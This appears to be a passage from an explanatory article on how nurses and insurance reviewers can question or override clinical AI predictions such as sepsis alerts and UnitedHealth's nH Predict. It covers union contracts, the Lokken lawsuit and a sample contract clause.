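A hospital has reason to insist on speed. Christopher Seymour and colleagues studied about 49,000 sepsis patients in New York emergency departments for a 2017 paper in the New England Journal of Medicine. Each extra hour staff took to complete a set of early steps, including blood tests and antibiotics, was associated with about 4% higher odds of dying in hospital. Roughly 23% of the patients died, so an hour's delay corresponds to about one more death per 140 patients.

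However, when University of Michigan researchers tested a widely used sepsis model from Epic, the health records company, only 12% of the hospital stays it flagged involved sepsis, and it missed about two-thirds of the real cases. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Epic responded that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes and that it has since released a second version.

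If 12% of flagged patients have sepsis, delaying treatment by an hour would lead to about one extra death per 1,200 alerts, and delaying it by fifteen minutes would lead to about one per 4,800. This estimate is rough because the New York study shows only an association, its patients may differ from those a model flags, and staff may already be treating some patients when the alert arrives. But giving a large dose of fluid to a dialysis patient is probably much more dangerous than a 1-in-4,800 chance of death, so Hart was right to wait. The same estimate would not justify nurses delaying their response to every alert by fifteen minutes, since a hospital group with 48,000 alerts a year could then expect about ten extra deaths annually.

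In the New York study, slower antibiotics were associated with more deaths, but the time taken to finish the fluids had no detectable effect. A nurse who doubts that a patient should get the fluids can therefore hold them while the blood tests and antibiotics go ahead. Hospitals make the nurse's choice harder than necessary when they treat the protocol as a single package to follow or override.

The American Nurses Association wants nurses to have final authority in all care decisions, according to HIT Consultant. That authority goes too far for a sepsis alert, because nurses also follow wrong predictions and may dismiss correct ones. Hart would have needed only the authority to hold one step until a doctor answered.

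### What the unions have won

On 26 October 2026, about 1,500 nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh ratified a contract that runs until October 2029. It includes the hospital's first agreement on AI, which the union says protects "staffing ratios and nurses’ clinical judgment" (Goldstein, 2026, *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases*). The hospital's owner welcomed the contract but did not mention AI.

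Protecting clinical judgment could mean that a nurse may override an alert, or only that the hospital won't replace nurses with software. The union's description doesn't establish a right to override or to refuse. The exact wording matters because nurses normally enforce a union contract through a grievance, and an arbitrator then interprets the contract. A nurse facing discipline can cite a clause such as "the nurse may decline to follow the output", but a mere statement that the hospital "values clinical judgment" would be far less useful.

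Other contracts are more clearly about consultation:

- In 2024, nurses at 17 HCA hospitals won "a say in the implementation" of technology such as AI, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses secure AI protections from HCA* reports.
- At Northwell's South Shore hospital in New York, nurses can review AI before the hospital introduces it. Pat Kane, executive director of the New York State Nurses Association, calls this a first for nurses' contracts in the state.
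- After a strike in early 2026, nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian reached a deal with what their union called its first AI safeguards there, according to Fortune (2026). AJMC (2026) lists similar safeguards at Montefiore and Mount Sinai. The unions' broad descriptions don't establish a right to override.

Mission Hospital in North Carolina may come closest to giving nurses a right of refusal. Drummond, a nurse who took part in the negotiations there, told Healthcare Brew that it is possible to opt out of the AI in Epic's records software. It is unclear whether one nurse can do this during a shift or whether the hospital has to switch something off for everyone. If the choice belongs to the nurse, opting out is a refusal that leaves the AI running for other patients.

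A right to be consulted is still worth having, because a triage nurse may be the first to point out that an alert will arrive in the middle of an examination. But it applies before the hospital starts using the system, when nobody has yet seen it fail on that ward, and it leaves the decision with management. Nurses from HCA hospitals were protesting against Timpani in December 2026, two years after winning the right to be consulted. Marissa Lee, a union leader, claims in WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026) that the app has led to nurses being wrongly disciplined. These nurses may work at different hospitals from those covered in 2024, and some may have had Timpani before the contracts, so their protest is only weak evidence that consultation failed. Hsu similarly reports for NPR, in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI*,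 that National Nurses United has got some hospitals to negotiate but hasn't been able to stop them using these systems.

The union has also asked for protection for nurses who override AI, according to OR Manager (2025). That protection would help someone in Beebe's position more than a committee seat would.

### The hospitals' case

Hospitals see AI as a way to treat patients sooner with the staff they have. Chris Harper, chief information officer of the University of Kansas Health System, says his organisation has used a model since 2013 to catch emergencies early. KCUR's *Doctors are embracing AI in Kansas City hospitals* (2026) reports that Carl Dirks of Saint Luke's in Kansas City calls AI a "workforce enabler" for a hospital struggling to keep clinicians. Wells and Park deny that there is a nursing shortage and blame cost-cutting, but a ward can be short of nurses for either reason.

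Kaiser Permanente, California's largest private employer, says AI "does not replace human assessment and care". It told the Los Angeles Times that it had offered the National Union of Healthcare Workers a commitment to bargain if new AI changes working conditions. The union's members in Northern California want a pledge that AI will only assist workers and never replace them, according to the newspaper's *Kaiser workers launch war against AI*. Kaiser's offer is stronger than consultation because a duty to bargain requires an employer to negotiate in good faith. But Kaiser would not have to agree to the union's demands, and the offer would not let a therapist or nurse decline to use a tool.

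Kaiser also has some of the best evidence that predictive alerts can save lives. Its Northern California hospitals use a model to predict which patients on ordinary wards are about to deteriorate. The alerts go first to specially trained nurses working remotely, who check the patient's record and call the hospital's rapid response nurse if they are worried. Gabriel Escobar and colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2020 that patients at hospitals using the system were about 16% less likely to die within 30 days than similar patients at hospitals that didn't have it yet. The hospitals didn't adopt the system at random, so other improvements may explain part of the difference.

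Under this arrangement, a remote nurse with time to look at the record judges each alert before anyone on the ward hears about it. The ward nurse can then argue with a person who can explain the concern, which is much easier than disputing a score. This costs more than sending every alert straight to the bedside. Because the remote nurse can't see the patient, the ward nurse still needs a way to disagree.

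### UnitedHealth and the predicted date

If the allegations against UnitedHealth are true, real insurance reviewers have had to stick to a predicted date. Its subsidiary naviHealth used software called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued in federal court in Minnesota, in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. They allege that the company used the software in place of doctors' judgment and cut off payment too early. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 and recovering from a broken leg and ankle.

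The same month, the health news site STAT reported that managers had told naviHealth staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, down from an earlier target of 3%. One former case manager said the company fired her for missing the target.

The target would let the reviewer disagree with the software in principle but leave her little room to do so in practice. If it applied to each patient, a prediction of 20 days would give her less than five hours of discretion. If it applied to the average of all her patients, she could give one person an extra week only by taking a week from others.

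UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to decide coverage. It describes the tool as a guide to what care a patient may need, and says it bases its decisions on Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan.

The most quoted figure in the lawsuit is the families' allegation that patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time, which they treat as the software's error rate. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, or about two of every 1,000 who are denied. The 90% figure is weak evidence about the other 998, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The true error rate could be far below 90% and still be alarming.

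In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims, largely because federal Medicare law ruled them out. He let two go ahead, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Those claims survived because UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that doctors and clinical staff would make these decisions, and a court can check whether the company kept that promise. The case then moved to the exchange of evidence. Tunheim did not rule on the allegations that the software made the decisions, that its predictions were wrong or that the company pressed its staff to follow them.

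In February 2024, a year before that ruling, the agency that runs Medicare told private insurers that they may use software to predict a patient's length of stay, but can't end payment based on the prediction alone. The reviewer could cite this guidance when she refuses to close a file on the predicted date, but it is addressed to the insurer and doesn't protect her job.

### Limits, trigger, authority and protection

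A right to refuse or escalate works on a shift only if the operator knows the system's limits, what should trigger an objection, what they have the authority to do about it, and that they won't be punished for doing it. Each of the arrangements in health care supplies some of this.

| Arrangement | Stated limits | Trigger | Authority | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UC Davis sepsis alert, as Beebe described it | None that she mentioned | The nurse's own doubt | A doctor must approve an override | Discipline if the nurse is wrong |
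| Kaiser's deterioration alerts | Adults on ordinary wards | A risk score above a set level | Remote nurse screens the alert; hospital staff decide on care | Not part of the alert system |
| HCA's scheduling | None that HCA mentioned | A patient-care need, according to HCA | Nurse managers, according to HCA; nobody on site, according to one nurse | Disputed; the union alleges wrongful discipline |
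| Allegheny General's contract | Not in the union's summary | Not in the union's summary | "Clinical judgment", undefined | Grievance, if the wording supports one |
| Contracts that promise review or "a say" | Nurses can ask for them | Introduction of a new tool | Consultation only | Little for a nurse who objects later |
| nH Predict, as alleged | None | None | Almost none in practice | One reported dismissal |
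| Texas safe harbor, for nurses only | The nurse's own competence | A good-faith belief that the work breaches a duty to patients | Ask for a review; refuse in some cases | Set out in law |

Texas nurses have the best protection, although legislators wrote the nurses' procedure for unsafe assignments, not software. Most of the AI arrangements are weakest on limits and protection, which is odd because both are easy to provide. A hospital that has tested its alert already knows which patients it tested it on, and a promise not to punish honest mistakes requires no action until someone makes one.

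A union and a hospital could cover all four in a short clause. This invented example is for a sepsis alert:

- **Limits:** The hospital has tested the alert on adults in general wards and the emergency department. It has not tested it on patients who are pregnant, on dialysis or being treated for blood cancer.
- **Trigger:** A nurse may object if the patient belongs to an untested group, or if a step in the protocol conflicts with what the nurse finds on examination.
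- **Authority:** The nurse may hold that step at once. Blood tests and any antibiotics already ordered go ahead unless the objection is to them. A doctor must answer within 15 minutes, after which the rapid response team decides.
- **Protection:** The hospital may not discipline a nurse who records an honest reason for the hold, even if the patient turns out to have sepsis.

An insurer would need to change the third item so that payment continues until a doctor has examined the patient's file. It would also need to drop any target for how closely its reviewers follow the predicted date.
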